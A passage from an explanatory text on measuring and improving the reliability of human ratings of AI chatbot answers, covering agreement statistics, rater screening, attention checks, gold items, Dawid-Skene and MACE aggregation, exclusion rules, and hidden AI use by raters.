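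Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" are especially misleading for AC1. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, compared the two measures on diagnoses of personality disorders. For one pair of raters judging schizoid personality disorder, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757, so the same diagnoses showed "moderate" agreement by one measure and "substantial" by the other. Vach and Gerke object to using the scale for AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, which adds that kappa and AC1 values can't be compared with each other.

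The choice of measure can change which question appears to have the best agreement. In *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, 28 AI systems answered questions from 100 patient cases. Three medical students rated each of the 2,800 answers on whether it answered the question, used the evidence in the patient's notes and used general medical knowledge, with three possible ratings for each. The study published the first two figures in each row below. The formula for several categories in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives AC1 from those figures and the published shares of each rating.

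| Question | Average agreement between pairs | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it answer the question? | 58.1% | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Does it use the evidence? | 76.5% | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Does it use general knowledge? | 62.2% | 0.16 | 0.51 |

The students agreed most on whether an answer addressed the question when agreement was measured by kappa, but most on whether it used the evidence when measured by AC1 or percent agreement. About 83% of all marks on the use of evidence were "yes", which lowers kappa and raises AC1. The paper calls the kappa of 0.35 "moderate", although it is only "fair" on both scales.

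### One rater or the average of several

Researchers who use numerical scores often publish the average of several raters' scores, which is more reliable than one rater's score. The Spearman-Brown formula, *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), gives the reliability of the average, where *k* is the number of raters and *r* is the reliability of a single rater's score. Researchers can also use it to plan how many raters they need.

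Suppose raters in the chatbot study also score each answer from 1 to 10, and a single rating has a reliability of 0.4. Then 40% of the variation in scores comes from differences between answers and 60% from the raters' errors. Averaging five raters' scores leaves the variation between answers at 0.40 but divides the variation due to error by five, from 0.60 to 0.12. The reliability of the average is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.12), or about 0.77. It would be 0.67 with three raters and 0.87 with ten.

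Both 0.4 and 0.77 are correct, but 0.4 is the reliability of a single rater and 0.77 is the reliability of the average of five. The team should report 0.77 if its results use that average, and 0.4 if it wants to show how far one rater can be trusted. James lists six common versions of the ICC, three for single ratings and three for averages. A reader who sees only "ICC = 0.77" can't tell whether the raters agreed well or whether there were many of them.

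Versions of the ICC also differ in how they treat strictness. If one rater scores every answer exactly two points lower than another, they rank the answers identically. An ICC for consistency is unaffected by the gap, while an ICC for absolute agreement treats it as error. Consistency is enough for comparing chatbots if every rater scores all of them. But if the team labels an answer safe when it scores at least 7, a two-point gap can change many labels.

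The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. It was also designed for averages, so it doesn't directly give the reliability of a majority vote on "safe" or "unsafe".

### From agreement to correctness

High agreement often serves as evidence that the ratings are right. Spelled out, the argument might run as follows:

1. The raters gave most of the answers the same mark.
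2. This would be unlikely unless something about the answers had led them to the same mark.
3. What led them to it was whether the answers were safe.
4. Therefore, most of the marks are right.

The first premise can be checked against the data, and it is true in the chatbot study. The second premise is weaker than it looks when almost all marks are "safe", because even random marks would match on about 89 answers. A chance-corrected measure can test the second premise, at least under its assumptions about how raters guess.

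No agreement statistic can test the third premise. If every answer has a correct mark, exactly one rater is wrong in each of the eight disagreements, so the raters' average accuracy can't exceed 96%. But both could be wrong on all 92 answers on which they agree, so their marks alone can't rule out an average accuracy as low as 4%. To narrow this range, the team has to know something about the raters or compare their marks with an outside standard.

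Shared ignorance is one way the third premise fails. Suppose two raters each judge a kind of answer correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time, so their agreement is good evidence. But if only one rater in ten recognizes a drug interaction, as in the warfarin example, two raters who agree on such an answer are right about 1% of the time.

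Raters can also agree because they rely on the same misleading cue, such as trusting an answer that is fluent, long or ends with advice to see a doctor. James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and can increase agreement for the wrong reasons. Similar experts can agree because they share a bias.

Adding more raters won't correct this. Suppose again that one rating has a reliability of 0.4, but only a quarter of the reliable variance reflects the safety of the answers. The rest reflects writing quality, which in this example is unrelated to safety. Going from one rater to five raises reliability from 0.4 to 0.77, but the correlation between the scores and the answers' actual safety rises only from 0.32 to 0.44. That correlation would never exceed 0.5, however many raters the team hired, because the scores would still mostly reflect writing quality.

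Even if all three premises hold for most of the answers, the conclusion may not extend to the difficult ones. Suppose 80 of the chatbot's answers are about simple matters, such as how to store a medicine, and the two raters agree on 79 of them. The other 20 concern drug interactions, and the raters agree on 13. Overall agreement is 92%, but agreement on the difficult answers is 65%. A team can raise overall agreement by adding easy items, even if the raters get no better at spotting danger.

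### When physicians see the reference answer

A study by Google researchers working on Med-Gemini, a family of medical AI models, shows how much agreement can depend on what raters are shown. The researchers wanted to find faulty questions in the test set of MedQA, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They recruited 18 American primary care physicians, and at least three answered each question. Physicians could choose more than one of the four options, then change their answer after seeing the official one.

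The physicians' choices overlapped by about 50% on average before they saw the official answer and by about 75% afterwards. On questions that Med-Gemini had answered incorrectly, the overlap rose from about 36% to 55%.

The physicians worked in primary care but answered questions from many specialties, and the researchers did not ask them to consult reference works, so the official answer may have helped them recall something they knew or notice a slip. If so, the higher agreement reflects better judgments. But the physicians may also have deferred to the answer because it was official. The study can't separate these explanations because everyone saw the same official answer. Showing some physicians a plausible but wrong answer, presented as official, would have revealed how readily they deferred.

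The physicians' responses suggested that about 2.9% of the questions had a wrong official answer, 3.8% lacked necessary information, and 0.7% were ambiguous. If some physicians deferred to the official answer, they probably overlooked some errors, so the true share of wrong answers would be higher. The researchers knew that seeing the official answer could bias the physicians, so they asked about missing information before revealing it. They could not do the same when asking whether the official answer was wrong, since the physicians had to see it to judge it.

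The study also reports much higher agreement (88% to 96%) on whether a question lacked information, had a wrong answer or was ambiguous. These figures measure how often each physician matched the majority verdict, which includes that physician's own vote. Three people answering yes or no will match their own majority at least two-thirds of the time on average, even if they guess. Such faults were also rare, so physicians could agree on most questions just by not reporting any.

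When a team uses raters to check an LLM judge or an older set of labels, the raters should record their own judgments before seeing the existing ones. Otherwise, their agreement partly reflects how persuasive the existing judgments were. The team should report both sets of judgments.

### What rating design does to agreement

Low agreement can come from the rating scale, so it doesn't show that the raters are bad. The medical students who rated the 2,800 answers had a kappa of 0.35 on one question and 0.16 on another. Kappa on whether an answer addressed the patient's question rose to 0.55 when the researchers merged "partially" with "yes". Much of the disagreement on that item was therefore about whether an answer was full or partial.

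The students' individual ratings also seem to have been good enough for ranking the systems. Ranking the systems on whether their answers addressed the question gave similar results with one student's rating per answer as with all three (a correlation of 0.96). The correlation is somewhat inflated because the single rating was one of the three, but it is also high because each system had answers to 100 cases, so random errors on individual answers largely averaged out. The same ratings would be much less useful for deciding whether a particular answer is good enough for a particular patient.

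*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of rating design. The study used 100 real patient questions, each with an answer by a physician, one by GPT-4 and one by Llama 3.1. Six physicians from the freelance platform Upwork rated the 300 answers on correctness, relevance and whether they communicated risks. Three physicians rated each answer as a whole and also rated up to six of its sentences individually.

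The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that guessing raters would choose all categories equally often. These are the results on a three-point scale:

| What the physicians judged | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

When the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one yes-or-no verdict per answer, agreement was 0.88 on correctness, 0.29 on relevance and 0.27 on risks. They therefore don't claim that rating by sentence improved agreement on risks.

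Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters can check whether a sentence is correct against medical knowledge, but need the rest of the answer to judge whether it is relevant. Highlighting sentences doesn't help raters much in judging whether an answer communicates risks, because they have to notice what is missing. The researchers propose testing whether checklists of risks would help. In the chatbot study, a list of symptoms that call for an ambulance might do the same.

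Some of the increase in agreement on correctness may come from the statistic, because Randolph's kappa doesn't correct for one-sided ratings. Average correctness scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 out of 1 for whole answers and from 0.93 to 0.99 for sentences. Two raters who randomly marked 97% of sentences correct and 3% incorrect would have a kappa of 0.91. The physicians may well have judged correctness more consistently by sentence, but the rise in kappa from 0.74 to 0.90 doesn't measure by how much.

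The design also changed which answers scored highest. The physicians' answers had the lowest correctness score when raters judged whole answers (0.78) and the highest when they judged individual sentences (0.99). Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook the greater length of the AI answers for better content. But the physicians' lower score may have been partly deserved, because a short answer can omit something essential even if every sentence in it is correct. The researchers acknowledge that sentence ratings can miss errors that arise between sentences, for example in dosages.

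Rating by sentence took almost twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Scores based on only three sentences correlated above 0.8 with those based on six, so a team that wants an average score can save much of this time by rating fewer sentences. Raters still have to read the whole answer to find one dangerous sentence in it.

### Disagreement as information

If even careful experts disagree, their disagreement may be worth reporting. James recommends publishing the distribution of ratings along with an agreement statistic, and says that preserving disagreement may be better than forcing a single correct answer in subjective tasks. In the case of the feverish four-year-old, a parent or developer learns more from "six pediatricians would wait until morning and four would not" than from "safe by majority vote".

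*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on why people disagree about whether online comments are toxic. It sorts the causes into four groups: differences between raters, problems with the comments, unclear instructions and randomness.

Raters differ in knowledge, culture, personal opinions and working habits. Some, for example, look for swear words instead of reading the whole comment. They may then flag a friendly apology in which the writer swears at himself and miss an insult that contains no swear word. Comments can also be hard to rate because they contain rare words, hidden insults or, in a long text, a single toxic passage, which raters in a hurry overlook. Instructions may leave out a rule or the context needed to judge a comment. Some variation is random, as when a rater clicks the wrong button or rates a borderline comment that they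 might rate differently on another day.

Most of these causes have counterparts in the chatbot study. A rater may look for the words "see a doctor" instead of reading the advice, or miss one dangerous sentence near the end of a long answer. But the team can't use the groups to decide which disagreements to keep. Zhang and colleagues' group of differences between raters includes both sincere differences of opinion and misunderstandings of local expressions by people who lie about where they live. The team should preserve the differences of opinion and prevent the misunderstandings.

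A more useful distinction in the same paper is between disagreement that shrinks when raters get more information, expertise or time, and disagreement that remains. To test which kind it has, the team can show raters who disagree about ibuprofen and warfarin the relevant page of a drug reference. If they then agree, the cause was missing knowledge. If two pediatricians have seen the child's temperature, history and symptoms and still disagree about waiting until morning, they probably accept different levels of risk. The team should provide the facts but not a recommended verdict, because raters might defer to it, as some physicians in the MedQA study may have done.

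### When disagreement is plain error

The main objection to treating disagreement as information is that some of it is just error. Zhang and colleagues admit that random slips are hard to tell apart from other causes. Suppose five raters judge 100 answers that each have a clear correct mark, and each rater slips on one answer in ten, independently of the others. About eight answers will then have a three-to-two split, and a team that reported every close vote as a difference of opinion would be wrong about all of them.

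If the same raters mark the eight answers again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier marks, most of the slips should disappear, but raters with different standards will mostly split the same way again. The team can also ask raters to explain their disagreements, as the raters of *ToxiREX* had to do. If a rater says she overlooked the word "not", the team should correct her mark, but a pediatrician who explains why he wouldn't wait until morning has given a reason to keep his.

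Asking raters to judge an answer again or explain their rating doesn't catch every error. A rater who doesn't know that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin will mark the answer "safe" again and give a sensible-sounding reason. To recognize the error, the team has to check the medical facts, even if most of the other raters agree with him.

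## Catching bad ratings and combining the rest

A team can look for bad ratings while raters are still working. Afterwards, it has to combine the ratings it keeps into one result for each answer. Most papers describe neither step. Of the papers Mei and colleagues read, 6% reported filtering out bad data, 22% reported some quality-control procedure, and about 30% explained how they resolved disagreements.

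### What each control can detect

Raters may mark an answer wrongly because they are careless or lack knowledge. They may also rate it differently from others because they hold a different view. Most of the usual controls detect only carelessness.

| Control | Carelessness | Missing knowledge | Difference of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past approval rate | Only if earlier customers rejected bad work | No | No |
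| Minimum time | Only very fast clicking | No | No |
| Attention check | Yes, until raters learn to spot it | No | No |
| Gold item (an item with a known answer) | Yes | Yes, if the item requires that knowledge | No, and a disputable item makes a different view look like an error |
| Repeated item | Yes, if the rater clicks at random | No, because the rater repeats the mistake | No, because a settled view and a settled mistake look alike |
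| Review by a second person | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer has the knowledge | Yes, if the reviewer asks for reasons |

### Approval rates and minimum times

On Mechanical Turk, a worker's approval rate was the share of their past tasks that customers had accepted. *Reputation as a sufficient condition for data quality on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2014) found that workers with rates above 95% rarely failed attention checks and gave better data than others. A 95% approval rate became a common requirement.

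Ten years later, requiring a high approval rate no longer helped. In *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, Shimoni and Axelrod (2025) gave a questionnaire about phone use to three groups of workers: 305 recruited without any requirement, 296 with approval rates of at least 95%, and 59 "Masters", whom Amazon had selected for good work. Each question appeared twice in different words, so an attentive person's two sets of answers should have correlated strongly. The average correlation was about 0.7 for the Masters and no more than about 0.2 for the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. A second experiment with a questionnaire about boredom gave similar results.

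Approval rates stopped separating careful workers from careless ones because customers rejected so little work that both had high rates. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers rejected only 0.5% of 40 million tasks, although studies most often find that 8% to 12% of responses are poor. Researchers seldom reject work because checking it takes time and many ethics boards forbid them to withhold pay.

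CloudResearch offers its own lists of approved and blocked workers instead. Hauser and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company, compared both groups with ordinary workers who had approval rates of at least 95%. Approved workers answered an average of 5.25 of six reading questions correctly, ordinary workers 4.61 and blocked workers 3.57. When asked what they would pay for a soda, 3% of approved workers named a price above $20, compared with 19% of ordinary workers and 36% of blocked ones. The lists seem to separate attentive readers from others, but the company had sorted the workers partly by similar questions. The results also don't show which workers know about drug interactions.

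A minimum time catches only people who click faster than anyone could read. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) had 276 Mechanical Turk workers compare summaries, then kept only the 25 who had spent longer than the estimated reading time and finished at least three tasks. Agreement stayed at almost the same very low level (an alpha of about 0.08), perhaps because some people had left the page open. Timing was more useful for investigating an individual. One worker in another of their tasks agreed poorly with the others and had often submitted ratings before he could have finished reading. Removing him raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.45.

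A 200-word chatbot answer takes about a minute and a half to read at the 130 words a minute these researchers assumed, but many people read much faster. A team can set a fairer limit by timing careful raters in the pilot.

### Attention checks

The usual attention check is an instruction among the items to choose a particular answer. Zhang, Mille and colleagues put a highlighted one in a task for 200 workers, and 62 failed it, even though all 200 had approval rates of at least 99% and more than 1,000 accepted tasks. The check did identify less consistent raters, since leaving them out raised average agreement from 0.25 to 0.41.

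Shimoni and Axelrod got a more discouraging result. Almost everyone passed their arithmetic checks, such as 17 − 12, which look nothing like the other questions. Only about 40% of the ordinary workers also agreed with two obvious statements, such as that a student who fails a very important exam is likely to be upset. Dropping those who didn't agree with both statements raised reliability in the group without requirements only from 0.11 to 0.16.

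Fewer than 20% of ordinary workers also passed the last check, which required them to choose the lowest of seven levels of agreement with the claim that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. The reliability of these workers was better but still below 0.5. The check was strict, since someone who chose the second-lowest level may well have read the sentence.

Experienced workers also learn to recognize checks. *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which training helped workers pass more checks but didn't improve their data. In the chatbot study, the team could put the instruction to mark "unsafe" in the middle of an ordinary-looking answer, where only someone who reads that far will find it.

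The number of misses that a team allows also matters. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three checks among every 30 social media posts and excluded a participant's ratings for those posts after two misses. Hakimi and colleagues required 80% correct in their study of TikTok comments, so a rater who got two of three checks right was excluded. If an attentive rater passes each check 95% of the time, allowing no misses in three checks excludes 14% of such raters, while allowing one excludes only 0.7%. But a person who picks at random between two options passes 12.5% of the time when no misses are allowed and 50% of the time when one is allowed.

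*The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) acknowledges that its checks may have been too sensitive. Excluding only people who failed more than one check would have removed 4.6% of its 564 participants. One check asked people to judge their own effort, which penalizes those who are hard on themselves.

Pass rates also vary with where participants come from. When *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* let participants miss one check in three, it excluded almost no one from Mechanical Turk or Prolific but between a fifth and a quarter of participants from two other sources. Readers therefore learn little from a pass rate unless they know how hard the checks were.

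### Setting a pass mark for gold items

Gold items can also reveal that a rater lacks the necessary knowledge. Suppose the team mixes ten answers that a pharmacist has already judged, five safe and five unsafe, into each rater's work and requires at least eight correct ratings to pass. For someone who guesses on every item, 56 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of right and wrong ratings have at least eight right, so the guesser passes 5.5% of the time. A rater who is right on 90% of items passes 93% of the time.

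The pass mark trades one error against the other:

| Correct marks required | Guessers who pass | Raters with 90% accuracy who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 37.7% | 0.2% |
| 7 of 10 | 17.2% | 1.3% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 26.4% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 65.1% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 4.3% |

Only adding gold items reduces both errors at once, but this costs money. If each rater judges 30 of the chatbot's answers, ten gold items add a third to the work. The test is also much better at catching guessers than mediocre raters. Someone who is right 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of getting at least eight of ten right and passing.

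Mistakes in the answer key also make accurate raters fail more often. If the key wrongly lists one of the ten answers as safe, the failure rate of raters with 90% accuracy triples to 21%. The team should use only items with a settled answer, which excludes the item about the feverish four-year-old. It should also include the kinds of danger it wants raters to catch, because a rater can recognize every overdose among the gold items and still know nothing about warfarin.

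*Play Favorites* (2025) made such items by writing AI answers that deserved low ratings on a particular quality. It calls them attention checks, though they also tested raters' judgment. The researchers removed anyone who failed repeatedly and had other raters redo their work. Average accuracy on these items in the final data was over 97%, partly because the people who kept failing them had been removed.

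### Repeated items and second readers

To test consistency, a team can show a rater the same answer twice, with other answers in between. People who click at random between two options will contradict themselves about half the time. The test won't catch people who always click "safe", or lay raters who believe that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. A careful rater who makes a mistake on one answer in ten, independently each time, will still contradict themselves on 18% of repeated answers, so the team shouldn't exclude anyone over a single contradiction.

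A second reader can catch all three causes, but only in the answers they read. Teams often send only disputed answers for review, which would miss the warfarin answer because the lay raters all agreed on it. The pharmacist should therefore also read a random sample of the answers that everyone marked "safe". If three of 90 such answers are dangerous, a random sample of 30 has a 71% chance of including at least one of them.

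### Majority votes and shared errors

Among the papers that Mei and colleagues judged to have adequately explained how they resolved disagreements, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the ratings and 17% had the raters reach a consensus.

If five raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.84

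With 25 such raters, the majority would be right 98% of the time. This gain depends on different raters making mistakes on different answers. If all raters got the same 30% of answers wrong, the majority would also be right only 70% of the time, however many raters there were.

Real errors usually lie in between. For example, each rater may be right 85% of the time on 80 ordinary answers but only 10% of the time on 20 answers about drug interactions. Average accuracy is still 70%. A majority of five is right on 97% of the ordinary answers but on fewer than 1% of the others, or 78% overall. Adding more raters could raise this to 80% at most, and would make the wrong verdicts on drug interactions look more certain.

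### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote counts every rater equally. USC/ISI's *Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation* gives the example of ten people who split five to five on a question. A team would have to toss a coin, unless it knew that one person who said "yes" was an expert and that one who said "no" always says "no". But the team seems to need the correct answers to find out who is reliable.

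Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way around this for patient records, where several observers may report different things and nobody knows the truth. In the chatbot study, their model would work as follows:

1. Give each answer a provisional label based on the votes. If four of five raters marked it "safe", treat it as 80% likely to be safe.
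2. Using these labels, estimate each rater's error pattern, meaning how often that rater marks unsafe answers "unsafe" and how often the same rater marks safe answers "unsafe". Also estimate what share of all answers is unsafe.
3. Use the error patterns to recalculate how likely each answer is to be unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Software such as Toloka's alternates between the same two estimates. For step 3, the program multiplies the overall share of unsafe answers by each rater's probability of giving the mark they gave if the answer were unsafe. It does the same for "safe" and compares the two products.

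Suppose that 10% of answers are unsafe. Raters A and B mark 90% of unsafe answers and 5% of safe ones "unsafe". C, D and E hardly ever object, and mark 20% of unsafe answers and 10% of safe ones "unsafe". A and B now mark an answer "unsafe" and the others mark it "safe":

- If it is unsafe: 0.10 × 0.9² × 0.8³ = 0.0415
- If it is safe: 0.90 × 0.05² × 0.9³ = 0.0016

The probability that the answer is unsafe is 0.0415 / (0.0415 + 0.0016), or 96%, even though the majority marked it "safe". The three "safe" marks are weak evidence because C, D and E also give that mark to most unsafe answers. The model can also use marks from a rater who has confused the two buttons, since marks that are usually wrong are still informative.

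### How MACE differs

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a simpler model for finding raters who click without trying. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) assume that on each item a rater either tries and gives the correct label, or guesses according to a fixed habit, such as always clicking the first option. MACE estimates each rater's guessing habit and how often the rater tries, which serves as a competence score.

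With four possible labels, MACE uses four numbers to describe each rater, compared with 12 in the Dawid-Skene model, so it is less likely to fit coincidences in the data. With only "safe" and "unsafe", both models use two numbers and can describe the same raters, except that MACE can't represent someone who has the two labels reversed. MACE also assumes in advance that all labels are equally common, which doesn't fit a study where few answers are unsafe.

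The name "competence score" can mislead because the score can't separate missing knowledge from carelessness. A lay rater who reads carefully, recognizes 80% of dangers and marks everything else "safe" gets the same score as an expert who clicks "safe" on a fifth of the items without reading them.

Both models often improve on majority votes, but only slightly when most raters are good. Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three of the language tasks from Snow and colleagues' study. When raters judged whether one sentence followed from another, MACE was right on 93% of items and the majority vote on 90%. On the order of events, MACE scored 94% and the majority vote 93%, and on word meanings both scored 99%. Leaving out the 10% of items with the least certain labels raised MACE's accuracy on the first two tasks to 95% and 97%.

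The gain was larger in an online game in which 294 players labelled expressions in texts, for example by whether they introduced something new. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, found that the majority vote was right on 88% of 5,892 items, MACE on 93% and the Dawid-Skene model on 94%. Seven players admitted to giving junk answers. Half of them were still right at least 55% of the time, because they almost always chose the most common label, which was usually right. Some of the 19 players known to be good were right only around 59% of the time, so low accuracy alone doesn't identify a careless rater. MACE gave one of the seven junk players a competence score of 0 and one of the good players 0.92.

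### When most raters share a mistake

Both models treat raters' errors as independent given the true label, so neither can recover the truth when most raters share a false belief. Suppose four lay raters and a pharmacist judge 100 answers. All five agree that 80 are safe and ten are plainly dangerous. Only the pharmacist marks the last ten, which recommend dangerous drug combinations, as "unsafe".

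The Dawid-Skene model will classify these ten answers as safe and estimate that the lay raters never make mistakes and that the pharmacist wrongly flags one safe answer in nine. The team would report that 90% of the chatbot's answers are safe when the true figure is 80%. MACE would similarly treat the pharmacist's ten correct marks as guesses.

Even if the team uses five of the ten drug combinations as gold items and gives the Dawid-Skene model their correct labels, the model still rates the other five as only about 4% likely to be unsafe. It learns from the gold items that lay raters miss some dangers, but it treats their four "safe" marks as independent evidence when all four come from the same gap in knowledge. The team would do better to have only pharmacists judge the answers about drug combinations.

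In simulations, Hovy and colleagues added up to 20 bad raters who clicked at random or always chose the same label. MACE needed fewer good raters than a majority vote to find the right answers, but the simulations didn't include raters who read carefully and shared a false belief.

### How studies combine the controls

Yu and colleagues combined most of these methods in a study where workers estimated how long people would stay in a city. They required approval rates above 95% and at least five seconds per task, and collected five ratings for each tweet. They discarded about 30% of the ratings for failed checks or random clicking. In each batch, they kept removing the worker with the lowest MACE score until alpha reached 0.6, then used MACE to weight the remaining ratings. On average, 2.5 of the five ratings per tweet remained.

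The five-second minimum and the approval filter probably did little, given the evidence from 2022 and 2024. Repeatedly removing raters is a bigger problem. Hovy and colleagues had warned that dropping the rater who agrees least always raises agreement, however good that rater's work is, and that there is "no natural stopping point" until one rater is left. They designed MACE to give weak raters less weight without discarding anyone. Yu and colleagues' final alpha of 0.68 is therefore mainly evidence that the procedure reached its target.

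Zhang, Mille and colleagues selected their raters before the main task instead. Of the 200 workers, 26 passed a qualification test, and 12 of these also completed ten long tasks. This selection cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12. Eight of the 12 finished the main task, with an alpha of 0.53. Filtering the 276 unselected workers by MACE score could produce a higher alpha of 0.75, but it discarded so many ratings that 12 of the 30 tasks had none left.

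High agreement among the selected workers again did not show that their ratings were correct. On a sample of 50 questions, their ratings correlated at 0.03 with experts' ratings. The confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to tell how well they agreed with the experts, if at all.

### Filters that remove honest minorities

*Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) found that some raters who disagreed with the majority about toxic comments clicked carelessly, some made occasional mistakes and some understood the comments differently. Filters based on disagreement can remove all three groups.

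*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested MACE, simple agreement measures and a similar method called CrowdTruth on subjective tasks. The methods were about equally good at identifying junk raters, but some were far more likely to remove honest people who disagreed with others. Most junk raters gave ratings distributed much like everyone else's. The ones the methods could reliably find tended to repeat a fixed pattern, while honest raters often looked more random. The methods worked best when they removed only a few people.

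*NUTMEG* partly solves this by estimating separate correct labels for different groups of raters. In simulations, it recovered most labels for both a majority and a minority that had a quarter as much data. But the team has to know which groups matter, and each item needs enough minority raters to distinguish a shared view from junk ratings. When the share of junk ratings rose from zero to 25%, accuracy for the minority fell by about 4%.

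Attention checks don't depend on anyone's opinion, but excluding people who fail them can also change who remains in a study. According to *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, women, older adults, professionals, students and people in the United States pass more often than others. If the chatbot team wants lay raters who resemble patients, it should replace excluded raters with people from the same groups.

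### Bad work and working conditions

Working conditions cause some bad ratings, but excluding raters treats those ratings as the rater's fault. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 86% of data workers worried about meeting their financial obligations, and 26% spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks. Workers also complained of time pressure and unclear standards for judging their work. Someone in that position has good reason to hurry when a task arrives. The survey didn't measure rating quality, so it can't show how many bad ratings these conditions cause.

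Pay may also explain some of the failed checks in *A Needle in a Haystack*. The qualification task paid $1, or $2 an hour according to the paper's cost table, and some of the 62 workers who failed may have decided that careful reading wasn't worth it. But pay can't fully explain poor data, since Shimoni and Axelrod paid Masters and ordinary workers the same $2 for 21 short questions and got very different results from the two groups.

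*Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on ratings, but only 24% of raters passed an attention check meant to be simple and visible, even though the researchers had filtered participants, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing. The paper concludes that crowd workers are unsuitable for judging long texts when the judgment may be subjective. The low pass rate could also mean that the task was too long for the pay or that the instructions were unclear. A trial with shorter texts or higher pay could have tested this.

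The pattern of failures can help a team decide whether the raters are the problem. If most raters miss the same gold item, the problem may be the item or the instructions. If raters start failing after 40 minutes, the sessions are too long.

### Fixing exclusion rules in advance

A team that chooses its exclusions after seeing the results can change the outcome, even without meaning to. Suppose ten raters each judge the same 100 chatbot answers. Eight of them each mark 92% of the answers "safe" and the other two each mark 72%, for an average of 88%. If the team decides that the two strict raters must have misunderstood the task and drops them, the average rises to 92%, but those two may have been the only nurses in the group. The team would probably have looked less hard for a reason to exclude them if they had been unusually lenient.

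The remedy is to write down the rules before collecting any ratings and, ideally, to register them publicly. For the chatbot study, they could read: "We exclude raters who miss two or more of four attention checks or mark fewer than eight of ten gold items correctly. New raters from the same pool will redo their work. We pay everyone who finishes." These rules don't depend on the marks given to the 100 answers under study, so they can't exclude anyone for disagreeing about them. Paying excluded raters means an honest person who fails by bad luck doesn't lose wages.

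Rules fixed in advance can still be bad, so the team should test them in the pilot to see whom they exclude. It should also publish its main result under more than one rule. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reported results for 165 respondents under its registered rules and for 156 after dropping everyone with a suspicious response pattern. One of its main estimates, the gap between two agreement scores, was 0.129 under the registered rules and 0.120 after it dropped people who had given the same answer throughout. Its conclusions therefore didn't depend on which exclusion rules it used.

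Sometimes a problem comes up that the exclusion rules don't cover, such as 40 identical submissions within a minute. The team can still exclude those submissions if it reports that it added the rule later and gives the result with and without them.

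## Raters who use AI, and AI in place of raters

A rater can paste the chatbot answer they were asked to rate into another chatbot and submit its verdict. Someone can also set up an automated agent, a program that completes the whole task while posing as a person. Researchers who use screening, gold items or majority votes assume that the ratings come from people, so if the AI use is hidden, they may publish a model's verdicts as human judgments. In a study that openly uses an LLM judge, the researchers know which model gave each rating and can measure its errors.

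### How hidden AI use distorts an evaluation

A team that only wants good translations may not mind if the translators used AI. AI use is a greater risk in an evaluation because the rating may come from the same kind of system as the answer. A gap in a model's knowledge of how ibuprofen interacts with warfarin can lead it to give a patient dangerous advice and then approve that advice when a rater consults it.

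In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, 410 raters gave more than 7,000 labels, some of them after seeing labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions didn't make raters faster, but raters felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers evaluated the model against labels given with suggestions, its F1 score for some themes was as much as 0.56 higher than against labels from unaided raters. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a theme or assigns it wrongly. These raters were free to reject the suggestions, and someone who consults a chatbot to save effort will probably reject even fewer.

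A chatbot can also help a lay rater pass a knowledge test. In the earlier screening example, raising the impostors' pass rate from 10% to 50% reduced the share of real clinicians among those who passed from 86% to 55%.

Raters who consult the same model will agree with one another, but their ratings amount to only one independent judgment. If two of the three people who rate an answer submit the same chatbot's verdict, that verdict wins the majority vote whatever the third person thinks. If 8% of raters do this, the chatbot's verdict determines the result for about 2% of answers. That share rises to 22% if 30% of raters do it, and to 93% if 84% do.

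### Estimates of how many people use AI

For *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paid 168 people on Prolific to summarize medical abstracts in at least 100 words. They trained a program to distinguish summaries written before ChatGPT from summaries by OpenAI's models, and it classed about a third of the Prolific summaries as AI-generated. The program had no information about copying and pasting, but it flagged 55% of the summaries by people who had copied text and only 9% of the others, which suggests that it was detecting actual AI use.

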